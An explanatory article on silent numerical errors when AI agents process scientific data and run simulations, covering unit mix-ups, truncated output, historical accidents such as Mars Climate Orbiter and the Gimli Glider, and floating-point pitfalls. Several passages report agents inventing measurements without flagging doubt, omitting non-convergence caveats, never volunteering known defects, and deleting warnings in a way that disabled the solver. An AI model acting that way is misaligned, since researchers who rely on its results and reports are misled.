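# Silent numerical failures when AI agents handle scientific data and simulations

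## What a silent numerical failure is and where an agent can cause one

A silent numerical failure is a wrong but plausible result that a computation returns without an error message or warning. Because the number is roughly the expected size, nothing prompts anyone to check it. Scientists have had such errors for as long as they have used computers, but language models now do much of the work of reading data files, converting quantities, writing and running code, setting up simulations and reporting results. At each of these steps, what a number represents can change without any visible sign.

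*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that model-written simulation code failed silently in 42 percent of 134 test cases, and that automated mathematical checks reduced that share to 1.5 percent.

### Silent, loud and benign errors

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by how much they matter and how easy they are to notice. Its example comes from molecular dynamics, which computes the forces on a set of atoms, moves every atom forward by a very short interval called the time step, and repeats this up to millions of times. Suppose a researcher asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

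If the simulation runs with a 1-femtosecond step instead, the physics is still correct and the run takes about twice as long. This is a benign error, a departure from the instructions that does not materially change the result. At 10 femtoseconds, the atoms overshoot so far between force calculations that the run crashes. This is a loud error, one that is apparent from a crash, a rejected input or an obviously impossible value. A 3-femtosecond step causes a silent error, in which the run finishes and the output looks ordinary but the thermodynamics are wrong. The fastest motions in many molecules, the vibrations of bonds to hydrogen, take only about 10 femtoseconds per cycle, so a 3-femtosecond step samples each cycle only about three times.

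Which settings are safe depends on the system. For example, nobody can judge a time step without knowing the masses of the atoms. In their own simulations of a battery electrolyte, Park and colleagues use steps of 2 femtoseconds while the hydrogen atoms have the mass of tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen that vibrates more slowly, and return to 1 femtosecond once the atoms have their normal mass again.

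Whether an error is loud or silent also depends on who or what checks the results. Park and colleagues count a temperature of 3000 kelvin in place of 300 as a loud error because the results are obviously unphysical. A chemist would notice that, but a program later in the pipeline will average the results without raising an error. Park and colleagues also hold that only inspecting the simulation script can catch a silent error. That claim is too strong, because a second run with a shorter time step would expose the silent error in their example, although someone would have to think of doing it.

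### Agents, harnesses, tool calls and schemas

A language model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An agent is a language model that works in steps by calling tools, running code and reading the results. The software that makes this possible is called the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula, agent equals model plus harness, and warns that usage has not settled. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word in the same broad sense, for software that gives the model context and tools and keeps track of the state of the work. Many harnesses also save a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps with its code, tool calls and intermediate results.

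A tool call is a structured request in which the model passes arguments, often bare numbers, to a program. A schema formally describes what the tool accepts or returns, such as the names and data types of its fields. Many harnesses follow the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such calls. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), includes an example of a weather service that returns a temperature. The schema declares the temperature as type "number", and the unit, degrees Celsius, appears only in a free-text description beside it.

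The specification's example gives humidity as a percentage, with a sample value of 65. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, the guide to the official Python kit for the same standard, gives it on a scale from 0 to 1, with a sample value of 0.83. Both schemas declare a plain number, so a program that expects a percentage and receives 0.83 will treat damp air as having less than one percent humidity, and the type check will pass. A developer could add limits of 0 and 100, but 0.83 falls within them. Limits of 0 and 1 would catch the opposite mistake, a value of 65. The Python guide shows that a schema can also catch a missing field. When the weather source stops sending humidity, the call fails and the model receives an error.

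### Units, dimensions, verification and validation

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time or pressure. A unit is a standard amount of that quantity, such as the metre for length. Adding a length to a time is a dimension error, and software that tracks dimensions can reject it. Reading 1013 millibars as 1013 pascals is a unit error. It makes the value 100 times too small, but a check on dimensions alone won't detect it because both are units of pressure.

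Much engineering software tracks neither. Abaqus, a program that engineers use to compute stresses in structures, has no built-in system of units. Its manual page *Units* tells users to leave unit names out of the input and to choose a consistent set of units, meaning one that needs no conversion factors. Someone who measures lengths in millimetres and forces in newtons must give mass in tonnes and will get stress in megapascals. The page also warns that American handbooks often list densities already multiplied by the acceleration due to gravity. An engineer who copies such a value in feet or inches enters a density tens or hundreds of times too large. A newer option lets users declare their units, but Abaqus' *UNIT SYSTEM* says it is for exchange with other programs and doesn't affect the simulation. Sandia National Laboratories' simulation code also leaves consistency to the user, and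 according to its *Consistent Units* page, only rotations have a fixed unit.

Checking a simulation involves both verification and validation. Verification is checking that a program solves its stated equations correctly, usually by comparing its results with a reference solution, which is a trusted answer from a formula, an established code or a measurement. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) checked a program that models underground carbon dioxide storage this way. They ran it on a textbook problem that has an exact formula, the slow settling of wet ground under a load, and the largest errors were about one percent when the steps were fine enough. Validation is checking that the equations and inputs describe the real system well enough for the purpose. There is no formula for deciding this, and Taverniers and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether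 their test scenarios resemble the practical problem at all.

A simulation can pass a physics check even if it isn't the simulation the user requested. Taverniers and colleagues requested an injection of 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1460 days, followed by monitoring with no injection until day 3650. The model wrote input files that set the rate to 10 or 5 kilograms per second and did not stop the injection on time. The program then compared the gas stored with the gas injected, found that they matched, and passed the run.

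### One pressure, from file to report

For example, a researcher might give an agent a data file and ask for the mean air pressure at a weather station over one year, to use as the surrounding pressure in a simulation. The pressure values pass from the file to the text the model reads, then into code or a tool call, the simulation, an output file and a written report.

An agent can cause a silent failure when it reads a data file. NCEI's *Global Surface Summary of Day Data (GSOD)* (2020) describes daily records from over 9000 stations, which a US government centre publishes as plain tables. The column headings are short codes, and the units are in a separate readme file. SLP is the pressure adjusted to sea level and STP is the pressure at the station, both in millibars. For a station 1500 metres up, the two columns differ by about 170 millibars, but both look like air pressures. A missing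 measurement is entered as 9999.9, which is a valid number, so a calculation that includes it still runs. If one such day is included in a year whose other 364 days all read 1013.0, the mean comes out at 1037.6. A meteorologist would find that odd for a yearly average, but a range check would not catch it, since single days of strong high pressure reach that value.

Under the CF Conventions, a standard for climate and weather data, a file can declare which value marks missing data, what factor a program must multiply the stored numbers by after reading them, and which direction is up on the vertical axis. These declarations help only if the program that reads the file applies them.

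**The text the model reads.** A model rarely sees a whole data file, only a printout of it. The table library pandas, which is widely used in scientific Python code, by default shortens large tables and limits decimal places when it prints them. The agent's harness may cut the printout further. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code removes the middle of a command's output if it exceeds a configurable length. In a 2026 forum post, *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a user of the coding agent Cursor complained that command output of a certain length was cut with no way to recover the rest. The one row with 9999.9 can easily be in the missing part. Code that works on the file itself still has every row and digit, so the harm comes when the model uses the printout to decide how to treat the data, or copies a rounded value from it.

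Sometimes the text itself abbreviates values. Plymouth State University's *Surface Observation Summary Info* explains a format that drops the leading 9 or 10 from sea-level pressures, so a reader must know the rule to turn 132 back into 1013.2. When the source is an image, a model may invent missing values. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that had to read measurements off a published figure and invented some of them without expressing any doubt. The researchers eventually extracted the measurements by hand. Invented values have the same format as real ones, so the next program accepts them.

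**The code or tool call.** The pressure usually loses its unit permanently at this step. The model writes a line that sets a variable to 1013.0, perhaps with a comment about millibars, but the computer ignores comments. A tool call carries the same risk. Model Context Protocol's example for the Ruby programming language includes a weather tool with an optional argument for Celsius or Fahrenheit. A model can omit the argument, and the tool returns the temperature as a number without a unit either way.

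**The simulation.** In LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, one line at the top of the input sets the units for everything that follows. LAMMPS's *units command* lists pressure in atmospheres under "real", bars under "metal" and pascals under "si". If an agent enters 1013 under "metal", meaning millibars, LAMMPS uses 1013 bars, about a thousand times atmospheric pressure. Water at that pressure is only about 4 percent denser than usual, so a simulation of water would run smoothly and give a density that few readers would question. The same mistake with the timestep is easier to notice, because a step of 1 means one femtosecond under "real" but a thousand under "metal", which is long enough to make any ordinary molecular simulation fail.

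Signs can also get flipped. Structural engineers usually count tension as positive, so a pressure is a negative stress, while soil and rock specialists often count compression as positive. The solver applies the load in the direction the sign gives, so a value entered under the wrong convention reverses the load.

**The output file.** The LAMMPS units setting also determines the units in the log and output files, so anyone who reads them later needs the input script to know the units. In one failure that Park and colleagues describe, an agent wrongly guessed the layout of a log file from another agent's simulation and picked the wrong moment of the simulation as the starting point for the next stage. The next stage could still start because there was data at that moment.

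**The report.** In the last step, the model turns numbers into sentences, and it can leave out caveats. In the study by Park and colleagues, one of the agent's reports gave a result without warning that it had not yet converged, meaning that the simulation was too short for the value to settle. Other reports on equally unsettled results included the warning. In the pressure example, the reader would see a mean of 1037.6 millibars but not how many days were missing.

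*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) uses the term "silent drift" for when a mistaken value from an early stage goes unchecked and carries through all the later ones because nothing forces anyone to examine it again.

### What changes when an agent replaces a script

Nearly all of these losses could also happen to a researcher using an ordinary script. But a script follows the same procedure every time, so if it mishandles 9999.9, it does so in every file, and one correction fixes them all. An agent writes a new procedure each time, and Park and colleagues saw the same prompt lead to both flawless runs and silent failures. A few good trial runs are therefore weak evidence of reliability. If an error occurs in one run out of ten, three trials will miss it 73 percent of the time. Errors are also more likely in long chains. If five handovers each go right 95 percent of the time, independently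 of one another, all five go right only 77 percent of the time.

An agent also reads error messages, edits its work and tries again, which removes loud errors but leaves silent ones in place. These repairs can also introduce new errors. While developing their harness, Taverniers and colleagues had the model rewrite an input file to remove some warnings. The rewrite removed the warnings, but it also removed the instruction that drove the solver, which then exited without computing a single time step.

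In many set-ups, the same model does the work, tests it and describes it. If it has mistaken millibars for pascals, the test it writes will probably repeat the mistake. In the astrophysics tasks of *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), the agent never volunteered a warning about known defects in its results.

Flexibility is also useful. An agent can open the readme, find the code that marks missing values and act on it, which a script can do only if its author thought of it. In three of the runs by Park and colleagues, the agent noticed that a result had not converged and extended the simulation, based on an instruction in plain English.

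### What different kinds of evidence can show

Accident reports trace a single wrong number to its consequences, often in great detail, because investigators had the records and a reason to investigate thoroughly. They cover only errors that somebody eventually found, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. Numerical theory can prove that a calculation must go wrong under given conditions, and by how much, but it doesn't show how often agents write such calculations.

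Researchers measure error and detection rates in controlled experiments, where they give an agent a task with a known answer or plant an error on purpose (a seeded fault) to see whether a check finds it. These rates apply to the models and tasks tested, and models change quickly. Audits of systems in use examine real work, but the right answer is often unknown, and auditors can count only the errors they recognise.

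Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks used to compare many models. Most accept an answer within a tolerance, a set distance from the reference solution. Under this scoring, a crash and a plausible wrong number count as the same failure, and a correct number from a wrong procedure can get full marks unless someone also reads the trace.

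## Accidents and retractions caused by numerical errors before language models

The best-documented silent errors predate language models. People made them by hand or with conventional software, and the consequences were serious enough that someone later reconstructed the calculation. The record is nearly complete for two accidents. In both, one group supplied a number in one unit and another group used it as if it were in a different unit.

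### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, minutes after it began braking into orbit around Mars. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a program on the ground recorded the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds.

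These firings were routine. The spacecraft kept its orientation with spinning flywheels. Its solar panel stuck out on one side only, so the pressure of sunlight twisted the spacecraft, and the flywheels had to spin faster and faster to counter this. Every so often, small thrusters fired so that the flywheels could slow down. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's path slightly, which the navigators had to allow for.

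The strength of such a nudge is its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A written specification for the file required newton-seconds. A firing of 1 pound-force second has an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds, but the navigation software counted it as 1 newton-second, so it underestimated every impulse by about 78 percent. The software on board the spacecraft did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

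Each firing had little effect, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft by 180 degrees every day to cancel out the twist from sunlight, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The tracking data could not correct the error either. Navigators measure a spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and these thrusters pushed mostly sideways. As a result, the true path drifted closer to Mars than the calculated one.

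On 8 September the navigators calculated the last planned course correction, aiming for a first pass 226 kilometres above the planet. In the week after the correction, their estimate of that altitude fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres. About an hour before arrival, when Mars's gravity was strongly affecting the tracking data, the estimate fell to as little as 110 kilometres. The spacecraft could survive a pass at 80 kilometres, so even the lowest estimate left a margin of 30 kilometres. After the loss, the navigators repeated the calculation with the correct unit and got 57 kilometres.

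The navigators had known for months that something was wrong. For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors made the thruster files unusable, so the navigators estimated the effect of each firing from the e-mail announcing it. The files became usable in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that they understated the effect of the firings. As the spacecraft approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways. The calculation that used only Doppler data consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the difference. The team discussed its concerns informally and by e-mail instead of entering them in the project's formal system for reporting anomalies.

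The spacecraft sent its own, correct figures for the velocity changes back to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the wrong unit. Navigators and spacecraft engineers met to discuss the velocity figures on 27 September, four days after the loss, and the error was found two days later. By then the faulty files had been in use for more than five months.

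The board called the wrong unit the root cause and named eight contributing causes. Three were that the faulty modelling of the velocity changes went undetected, the navigators did not know the spacecraft well, and the team did not carry out a fifth course correction that could have raised the path. That correction had been discussed shortly before arrival but not prepared or tested. The other five were weaknesses in systems engineering during the move from development to operations, communication between teams, navigation staffing, training, and testing of the ground software. The navigation team had joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in testing that software, and was also running two other Mars missions.

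In an early statement, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed its failure to detect the error more than the error itself. The timeline supports this, since the project had more than five months to catch the error, along with a written specification and a second source of data.

### The Gimli Glider, 1983

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude while flying from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa. In *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, Lockwood (1985) reconstructed the fuel calculation from witness testimony and a handwritten sheet of figures.

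The 767 was new to the airline and measured fuel in kilograms, while most of the fleet still used pounds. Fuel trucks delivered in litres. Normally this didn't matter because the cockpit gauges showed the weight directly, but that day all the gauges were blank. Mechanics measured the depth of fuel in the wing tanks with calibrated sticks and used a table to convert centimetres to litres. To convert litres to kilograms, they needed the fuel's density, about 0.8 kilograms per litre. The man who fuelled the aircraft gave them 1.77, the density in pounds per litre.

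| Step | With 1.77, taken as kilograms per litre | With the right density |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Its weight | 13,597 "kilograms" (really pounds) | 6,180 kilograms |
| Weight to add to reach 22,300 kilograms | 8,703 | 16,120 |
| Volume to add | 4,916 litres | 20,036 litres |

The right-hand column uses a density of 0.805 kilograms per litre, which Lockwood gets by dividing 1.77 by 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram. The fueller suggested rounding the result up and pumped 5,000 litres, a quarter of what needed to be added for the flight. This brought the total to 12,682 litres, which multiplied by 1.77 gives 22,447, just above the required minimum. The fuel actually weighed about 10,200 kilograms, so the aircraft left Montreal about 12,100 kilograms short.

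Airline staff called the density "specific gravity", which properly means density relative to water. Jet fuel floats on water, so its specific gravity is below 1, and a figure of 1.77 should have looked wrong. But staff used 1.77 every day for the rest of the fleet, so it was familiar. Nobody looked up the density in the flight manual, which gave 0.80 and a formula for converting to kilograms.

Four people worked on the calculation in Montreal, and none of them had been trained to do it. One technician, Rodrigue Bourbeau, gave up because he was unsure what he was doing. Another, a Mr Ouellet, correctly suspected that the result had to be roughly halved to get kilograms, but he ran out of space on his sheet of paper and left the work to the others. Captain Pearson checked the figures with a hand-held flight computer and declared them mathematically correct. The multiplication was right, but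 nobody had checked the number that went into it.

Pearson had also asked for a second measurement in Ottawa. Mechanics there found 11,430 litres, a fueller supplied a density of 1.78, and Pearson calculated a little over 20,000 kilograms. This matched what he expected to have left after the short first leg, so the check seemed to confirm the Montreal figure. The true weight was about 9,250 kilograms, but the check could not reveal the error because it used the same wrong density as the original calculation.

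The error became apparent shortly after 8 p.m. Central time, when cockpit instruments warned of low fuel pressure. Both engines soon stopped. Pearson, an experienced glider pilot, landed the aircraft on a disused military runway at Gimli, Manitoba, and the passengers and crew got out safely.

Lockwood rejected the popular explanation of a "metric mix-up" as simplistic and inaccurate. The gauges were blank because Ouellet had switched a faulty part back on for a test, got distracted and forgot to switch it off again. After a misunderstood conversation with the previous captain, Pearson believed that the aircraft had been flying with blank gauges since the day before. Air Canada's rules forbade taking off with blank gauges. The airline had failed to make anyone responsible for calculating fuel by hand or to tell its fuellers that the 767 needed a different density. That morning in Edmonton,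 another fueller and crew had calculated the fuel for the same aircraft correctly. Their captain knew from experience that the density should be about 0.8.

### Flight 6316, the Patriot battery and the Sleipner platform

Korean Air Cargo Flight 6316 took off from Shanghai on 15 April 1999. Chinese controllers gave altitudes in metres, but the crew worked in feet. Aviation Safety Network records that the controller cleared the flight to 1,500 metres, or about 4,900 feet. As the aircraft passed 4,500 feet, the captain asked about the altitude, and the first officer twice confirmed 1,500 feet. The captain believed the aircraft was 3,000 feet too high, when it was 400 feet too low, and pushed the nose down hard. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the aircraft hit the ground 16 seconds after it began descending, killing the three people on board and five on the ground.

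Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned XLIV* reports that the first officer had already confused metres with feet once, during engine start, when he passed on an instruction to climb to 900 metres as 900 feet and the captain did not question it. But the wrong unit doesn't explain the whole accident, because a pilot who believes he is 3,000 feet too high can still descend gently. The investigators gave the violence of the captain's reaction equal weight in their finding of probable cause. In the last minute, the pilots were also puzzled by the wing slats and by the aircraft's general behaviour.

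A much smaller error led to more deaths at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for the US Congress, found the cause in the system's clock. The Patriot counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into a form with limited precision, which made the result slightly too small. The error was about one part in a million, but it grew with the running time:

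| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Once the radar detects a missile, the system predicts where it will be next and searches only that region of the sky. After about 20 hours of continuous running, the missile would fall outside the region, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

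Programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the Patriot software but not others, a detail from Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that many retellings omit. The prediction depends on the difference between two times, so most of the error would have cancelled if both had drifted equally.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the US Army received Israeli data showing that the region had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation, and they assumed that the Israelis were unusual in running the system for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would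 have reset the clock in about a minute. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The loss of the Sleipner A platform was a failure of simulation. The platform's concrete base, a cluster of hollow cells 110 metres high, was meant to stand on the floor of the North Sea. On 23 August 1991, while workers were lowering it into a Norwegian fjord for a test, a wall cracked and the structure sank within 18 minutes. The designers had used the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces, here 23,000, and calculates the forces on each. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the value of the lost structure at 180 million dollars and the total loss at about 700 million.

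Statoil, the company that had ordered the platform, investigated the loss and found that the calculated shear forces in the failed area were only 53 percent of the correct values, according to *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). Shear forces push one part of a wall to slide past the next. The force error alone did not sink the platform, because the design formulas also overestimated how much shear the wall could resist, as Collins and colleagues found. The formulas predicted that the wall would hold until the water stood 120 metres above it, but it failed at about 65 metres. Statoil also faulted the layout of the steel reinforcement and the lack of a separate design for the joints where the walls met, and concluded that the joint would have been unsafe even if the forces had been calculated correctly.

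The software also selected which locations engineers should check by hand, after examining thousands of them under hundreds of loads. Because it had underestimated the force and overestimated the strength, it did not select the ends of the wall that failed. Formal quality assurance also missed the problem. The analysis dated from late 1988 and early 1989, so the error went undetected for about two and a half years, until the wall cracked. For the replacement, the engineers returned to hand calculation because correcting the software would have taken too long.

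### Altered data in published science and public records

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group in California published the structures of several proteins that pump substances out of bacterial cells. The group worked out the structures from the way crystals of the proteins scatter X-rays. Small differences between pairs of measurements show which of two mirror-image arrangements is the real one. A data-processing program swapped the two measurements in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference but left its size unchanged. The numbers therefore looked normal, and the group fitted its models to a mirror image of the true map of electron density.

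The error lasted for five years. In 2006, Dawson and Locher published the structure of a related protein in *Nature*, and it was incompatible with Chang's. Chang traced the conflict to the program and retracted five papers. Greg Miller's *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006), a news article in *Science*, reported that other researchers had struggled to persuade journals and grant reviewers to accept correct biochemical results that did not fit the published structures.

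Spreadsheets corrupted data more widely. Zeeberg and colleagues showed in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004) that Microsoft Excel's default settings turned gene names such as DEC1 into dates and some laboratory identifiers into numbers, so that 2310009E13 became 2.31 × 10¹⁹. The file did not keep the original text. The problem was still common when Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta scanned files attached to papers from 18 journals for *Gene Name Errors Are Widespread in the Scientific Literature* (2016). They found altered names in 704 of the 3,597 papers that had gene lists in Excel format, or about one in five. They did not count how many papers reached wrong conclusions as a result, and many of the errors may have been harmless. In 2020 the committee that names human genes changed some names to avoid the conversions. MARCH1, for example, became MARCHF1.

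In autumn 2020, a spreadsheet limit delayed England's response to COVID-19. Public Health England was loading positive test results from laboratories into a central system. Some files went through an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows, so any further rows were left out. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases were missing from the daily figures. Patients received their results, but contact tracers did not receive the cases. Staff found the problem after about a week. In *Measuring the Scientific Effectiveness of Contact Tracing* (2021), Fetzer and Graeber estimated that the missing cases were around 20 percent of the total and found more infections and deaths in the areas with the most delayed cases.

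### What the cases have in common

Most of these errors arose where one person or program passed a number to another. The contractor's software passed impulses to the navigators, a fueller passed a density to a flight crew, and a controller passed an altitude to a pilot. The program that reversed Chang's data also came from another laboratory, according to a 2010 article by Zeeya Merali in *Nature*. The number usually arrives unchanged, but without the information needed to interpret it. The Patriot clock is an exception because its error arose within one system. There, the limit on running time did not reach the operators. The system's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place.

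People often saw a sign of the error but found a reason to dismiss it. The Army thought the Israeli data untypical, and reviewers doubted the biochemists rather than the protein structures. NASA's navigators kept looking for an explanation but never traced the problem to the unit of measurement. These reactions were understandable, because each sign was weaker than the thing it contradicted, whether that was a published structure or a navigation process that had worked for 30 years. Other cases offered little warning. Neither Statoil nor Collins and colleagues mention any visible symptom at Sleipner before the wall broke.

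Several checks failed because they depended on the error they were supposed to catch. The Ottawa crew measured the fuel again but used a density in the same wrong unit. The captain of Flight 6316 asked about his altitude twice, but both times he asked the man who had misunderstood it. At Sleipner, the engineers used faulty output to choose which places to check. By contrast, another group's work on a different protein, with different data and software, exposed Chang's error.

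### The limits of case reports

Accident reports give no error rate, and they mostly cover errors that ended in disaster. A wrong unit that makes a result only slightly worse, or that someone notices in time, usually leads to no inquiry. Ziemann and colleagues counted the papers with gene name errors among all those with suitable files, so their study does give a rate, though only for one kind of error that a program can recognise automatically.

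Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Readers of the Mars report know which discrepancy mattered, but the navigators did not know this at the time. The report does not include a count of the discrepancies that they investigated and rightly dismissed on this and other missions. Without that count, we can't tell whether following up every such sign would have been practical.

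Investigators also tend to settle on a single cause. NASA's rules defined a root cause as the first action in the chain of events that someone could have controlled, and under that definition the board singled out the unit error. For Sleipner, Ivar (1997) names two simultaneous errors, while Statoil named three. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, argues that there was no error. In his view, the designers did good work by the standards of the time, and investigators constructed the "fundamental error" afterwards, under pressure to build a replacement quickly and to settle who would pay. Secrecy during the legal dispute then kept other explanations out of the public record until 1997.

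Wackers accepts the technical findings, including a large underestimate of the shear forces, which he puts at 43 percent, while Statoil's figure implies 47. His argument is about blame and how visible the mistake was, and he argues persuasively that it was hard to see from inside the project. He quotes a professor who said that any second-year student with a slide rule would have spotted it, and replies that this is true only for someone who already knows where to look. Collins and colleagues, however, maintain that simple hand calculations can produce most of the important design figures for even the most complex structure. An engineer could have done such a calculation without suspecting an error, but would still have had to choose to check the wall where the forces were underestimated.

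## How numbers go wrong without an error message

Most of the accidents above began with a number in the wrong unit or format, but a calculation can also go wrong when its input is correct. Silent errors fall into six classes by mechanism: units and scales, how computers store numbers, the conventions of data files, the approximation of continuous equations by finite calculations, the choice of equations and options, and how language models handle digits. An agent can run into all six in a single task. Only the language model errors are new, and their causes are the least understood.

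### Units and scales

*Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, from tianpan.co, gives the example of an agent that should refund a customer 42 dollars and calls the refund tool with the amount 4200. The call is correct if the tool counts in cents, but it pays out a hundred times too much if the tool counts in dollars. The schema accepts the call either way, as it did with the two humidity scales. An upper limit doesn't help much, since refunds of 500 dollars and of 500 cents are both ordinary. The right unit can also depend on the currency. The payment service Stripe counts dollars in cents but yen in whole yen, so an agent that always multiplies by 100 charges customers paying in yen a hundred times too much. Timeouts are ambiguous in the same way, since 30 can mean seconds or milliseconds.

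The same post suggests that models guess the wrong convention because it appears more often in their training text. That is plausible, but the post has no measurements to support it.

The small model Qwen3-4B made related mistakes in tool calls recorded in *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026). Asked to order "a five pound bag of rice", it entered 5 in the field for the number of items. For France in the 17th century, it entered 16, but the correct entry was 17 because the tool's description gave 18 as the code for the 1700s. Both wrong entries were valid whole numbers.

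Some services report no error when they misinterpret an argument. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search returned 28,417 results when the range was in the service's required format, "51,200", but 160,884 when it was written as "51-200". The larger number was exactly what a search with no range returned, because the server had dropped the filter. Both responses carried a success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a well-formed response that does not answer the request.

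Inside a calculation, a check on dimensions would pass all four of these mistakes:

| Mistake | Correct result | Wrong result | Why the wrong result looks plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Celsius instead of kelvin for a sealed gas heated from 20 to 40 °C | Pressure rises by 7 percent | Pressure doubles | Gases do reach twice their starting pressure |
| Using the natural logarithm for the pH of a solution with 10⁻⁴ moles of hydrogen ions per litre | 4.0, an acid | 9.2, a base | pH usually lies between 0 and 14 |
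| Using grams instead of kilograms per mole for the density of air | 1.2 kg/m³ | 1,200 kg/m³ | Many liquids have this density |
| Entering growth of 0.5 percent an hour as 0.5, for 1,000 bacteria over ten hours | 1,051 bacteria | 57,665 bacteria | Many bacteria grow this fast |

The logarithm mistake is easy to make because "log" is the natural logarithm in Python and R but has base 10 in Excel. Celsius conversions are easy to get wrong because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A temperature difference of 10 degrees is the same in Celsius and kelvin, but a temperature of 10 °C is 283.15 kelvin, so conversion code must distinguish temperatures from temperature differences.

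Language models also make mistakes when they convert units in text. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), 265 of Mistral Small 4's 301 wrong conversions were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The model may have calculated the answer in a smaller unit, such as millimetres, and then labelled it as metres, but the paper notes that the outputs don't reveal the cause. For *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers changed 180 minutes to 10,800 seconds in a half-finished solution and gave it to models to complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the change and went back to minutes, while GPT-4o-mini continued in seconds and answered 9,600. The paper advises caution about such results because many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

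### How computers store numbers

Computers store most fractions approximately. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits, so each rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 10¹⁶.

This error is nearly always harmless, but it matters when a program's next step depends on an exact value. Suppose a loop starts at time 0 and adds 0.1 seconds as long as the time is below 1. After ten additions, the stored time is 0.9999999999999999, so the loop runs once more and the simulation covers 1.1 seconds instead of 1. Rounding errors can also build up over many operations, as they did in the Patriot's clock.

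Subtracting two nearly equal numbers cancels their matching leading digits, so any earlier rounding error becomes a much larger fraction of the result. This is called cancellation. The 32-bit format, which many programs use for speed, keeps about seven digits, so it stores a pressure of 101,325.02 pascals as about 101,325.0234. Subtracting a background pressure of 101,325 leaves 0.0234 pascals, which is 17 percent more than the true difference of 0.02. The subtraction itself is exact, so all of this error comes from rounding the original pressure.

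Because of cancellation, a finer calculation can be less accurate. A common way to estimate the slope of a function f at x is

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

with a small step h. The formula's own error shrinks in proportion to h, but the rounding error grows in proportion to 1/h. In 64-bit arithmetic, the best h is often around 10⁻⁸. For the function eˣ at x = 1, a step of 10⁻¹⁵ gives a slope of 3.109, while the true value is 2.718. An agent that reduces the step "for accuracy" gets a wrong answer of the right size.

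**Overflow and underflow.** A 32-bit whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647. In many programs, larger results wrap around to the other end of the range. For example, 70,000 times 70,000 should be 4.9 billion, but a 32-bit array in NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, gives 605,032,704 without a warning. Numbers can also be too small. The product of 400 probabilities of 0.1 is too small for the 64-bit format and becomes zero. If a program compares two hypotheses by multiplying probabilities, both products can become zero, making the hypotheses look equally likely.

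**Reduced precision.** Suppose a simulation stores its clock as a 32-bit floating-point number and adds 0.001 seconds per step. Above 16,384 seconds, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.00195 seconds apart, so each addition rounds up to 0.00195 and the clock runs at almost twice the correct speed. A run set to end at 30,000 seconds will finish normally after simulating only about 24,000 seconds. From 32,768 seconds the gap is twice as wide, so each addition rounds down to zero and the clock stops.

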